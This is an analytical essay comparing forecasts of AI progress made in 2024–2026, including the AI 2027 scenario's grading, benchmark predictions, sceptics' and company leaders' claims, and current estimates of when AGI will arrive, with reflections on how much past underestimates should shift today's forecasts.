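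AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 survey in the same series. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the respondents' median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054. AI did so in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. These researchers answered at about the same time as the AAAI's respondents, so their large error is a reason to give the 76% less weight. It is not a reason to ignore the 76%, because a program can check a proof and nothing comparable exists for AGI.

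### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which repeatedly asks for predictions from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI than most of its members.

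| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | passed in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
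| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | no large effect yet (most forecasters) | no large effect yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

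The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025. Extending that line in percentage points gives about 66% for September 2026, well below the actual 94%. A better method is to extend the odds, which are the number of problems solved divided by the number unsolved. The odds multiplied by about 33 in the same 13 months, and nine more months at that rate gives 88%.

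The first three rows of the table are closer to one forecasting failure than to three separate ones. All three tests cover mathematics or programming, and anyone who assumed that the post-2024 trend would fade would have underestimated progress on each of them. Forecasters also overestimated progress on at least one programming test, SWE-bench Verified. In a separate survey, they expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the best model reached 81%.

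The panel's survey asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The institute reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance that the average expert gave to rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that these are different quantities. An expert who was certain of moderate progress but expected a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" would have answered 25%. The institute has since revised its report. The forecasts in the table don't have this problem.

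Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of METR's time horizon was too low for much the same reason as Todd's. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about half of the 24 hours she expected by the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of December. Her new guess may be slightly too high. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September, it will be about 80 hours by then.

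Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters thought this was a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she again thought it was about right. Full automation almost certainly won't happen in the few weeks left. Events given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so we can learn very little about her judgement from this.

Extrapolation has also done fairly well at predicting AI's progress in forecasting, where feedback is slower than in mathematics. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extend trends had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. He met a startup founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Stories like this are poor evidence, because people whose bots lost money are less likely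 to tell them.

A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus is a better test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored 20 points below a team of ten professionals in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 below in spring 2026 and 0.26 below that summer. The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant, so the bots have roughly caught up, though the four best individual forecasters were still human.

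### AI 2027

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress, but one well-known scenario overestimated it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might take over AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. These views are consistent. For example, if 2027 has a 20% chance and each later year has a smaller one, 2027 is the most likely year even though the event will probably come afterwards.

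Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, graded it in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, so changes that the scenario predicted would take a year took about 18 months. By July, with more data, their estimate had risen to about 75%. Todd cites a range of 70% to 90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

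The scenario overestimated the best SWE-bench Verified score for mid-2025, projecting 85% when the actual figure was 74.5%. It underestimated how much the leading AI company would be earning in September 2026, projecting $38 billion a year when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The overall grade depends on some debatable choices. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% when they averaged over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% when they averaged over individual predictions. METR's 80% time horizon had moved at 66% of the pace on the graph Lifland and Kokotajlo originally published, but that graph contained an error. It had moved at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from their model.

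Their slower estimates of the pace imply only a modest delay. The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI fully automating coding in January 2027 and reaching superintelligence in December 2027, 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the dates would be late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the dates would be about August 2027 and December 2028. They expected longer delays than this, because they thought growth in training compute and research staff would slow.

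Their dates have since moved back towards 2027. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April he changed the date to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). One reason was that Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough to cut the 80% time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

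In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecast dates only slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also began using estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means an AI that a company would choose to rely on entirely rather than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

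They estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They based this on METR's estimate that the pace of progress had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The 1.7 figure put the real world five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November at less than 4%.

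Lifland and colleagues then kept the model but used only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of AI's effect, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves the least trust because it comes from the few simulations that matched a result the model made very unlikely. Such a result may mean the model is wrong, in which case those simulations are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues call their own search for the model's mistake highly preliminary, and they also rely on METR's disputed 80% figure.

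### Predictions by sceptics and companies

Gary Marcus made one of the clearest mistakes on the sceptical side. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that arrived in 2026. According to Todd, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

A forum post from April 2025, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, is harder to score. Its prediction, which includes that AGI will not even be imminent by then, can't fail for another three years. But it gives more than a dozen reasons, and we can already check some of them:

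- **ARC-AGI-2.** The post treated the models' very low scores as a stark sign of weakness. The best score is now 95.8%. One commenter had suggested that models might "grok" the puzzles within a generation or two and jump to very high scores, which is roughly what happened.
- **The pace of progress.** The post called it slow and incremental, which no longer fits any of the main measures.
- **Driverless cars.** It called progress dismal, which is hard to say of Waymo now, despite its cars' trouble with unusual situations.
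- **Productivity.** It said that AI had had little if any clear effect on the economy. Todd's review still finds no large effects on GDP or employment.

The reasons about what models can do have held up worst, and the one about the economy has held up best. The post's author had also said in the comments that even 100% on ARC-AGI-2 would not demonstrate AGI, so the author can accept the score and keep the prediction without contradiction. Still, the author should be less confident in the prediction after losing several of the reasons for it.

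Company leaders tended to predict the right developments but expect them too early. Todd finds that a reader who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. For example, Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 90% of its code in September 2026, 18 months after the prediction, but that figure covers only Anthropic's own code, and such a prediction comes true most easily at a company that makes coding agents.

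Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei had also said AGI "could come as early as 2026". With less than four weeks of the year left, no system clearly meets the stricter definitions. But the words "could come as early as" make the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong, whatever year it names.

### Current dates for AGI

In November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Kanchwala reported in October that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. The most confident dated forecast to the contrary is still *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, from November 2025.

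| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | An agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | by late 2028 or late 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* | A system that learns new skills quickly and efficiently | under 0.1% before the end of 2032 |
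| Sandkühler and colleagues' 2023 survey | Unaided machines that outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |

Forecasts differ partly because forecasters define AGI differently. A system could do everything Legg's minimal AGI requires after enormous amounts of training, yet merely have collected skills by the sceptical post's definition, so Legg and the post could both turn out to be right.

They don't explain all of it. Lifland and colleagues' milestone is far harder than Legg's, because a system that beats top experts at virtually everything can also do what most people do. Anyone who gives the harder milestone a 50% chance before 2028 should give Legg's a much higher one. Legg's 65% therefore reflects a more cautious view of progress than theirs, although the numbers are similar. Hassabis also can't agree with the sceptical post, because the full range of human abilities includes learning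 quickly.

### What past underestimates justify

Forecasters who expected benchmark progress to slow in 2025 or 2026 were wrong, and so was the S-curve in which time horizons levelled off at a few hours. Anyone making the same prediction for 2027 should explain what has changed.

This doesn't mean we should move every date in today's forecasts closer. Todd corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate, so correcting such forecasts again would count the same error twice. Cotra's second guess already looks a little high. Kokotajlo's dates moved later after *AI 2027* and then earlier again, so a fixed correction would have made some of them worse.

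No forecast of AGI from refined LLMs has clearly succeeded or failed yet, whether it gave a date of 2027 or 2047. A superforecaster whose FrontierMath forecast was three years too late underestimated how quickly models would get better at problems with a checkable answer. That is some reason to doubt the same person's AGI date, because AGI also requires solving such problems. It is much weaker evidence about whether an LLM can learn a job over several months, which FrontierMath doesn't test.

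Forecasters have done better on economic effects. Most expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and they were right. People adopted AI faster than forecast, as measured by revenue and the share of work tasks it helps with, but from such a low base that the effect on the whole economy would be hard to see. If AI helped with 5.7% of tasks and cut the time each one took by 30%, it would save about 1.7% of working time. Adoption has lagged far behind what models can do, so a forecaster who is right about capabilities could still be years too early about jobs.

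Legg's forecast and the one by Lifland and colleagues both have deadlines at the start of 2028. Legg's test for minimal AGI takes months, so a model released in late 2027 could meet the deadline without anybody knowing until well into 2028.
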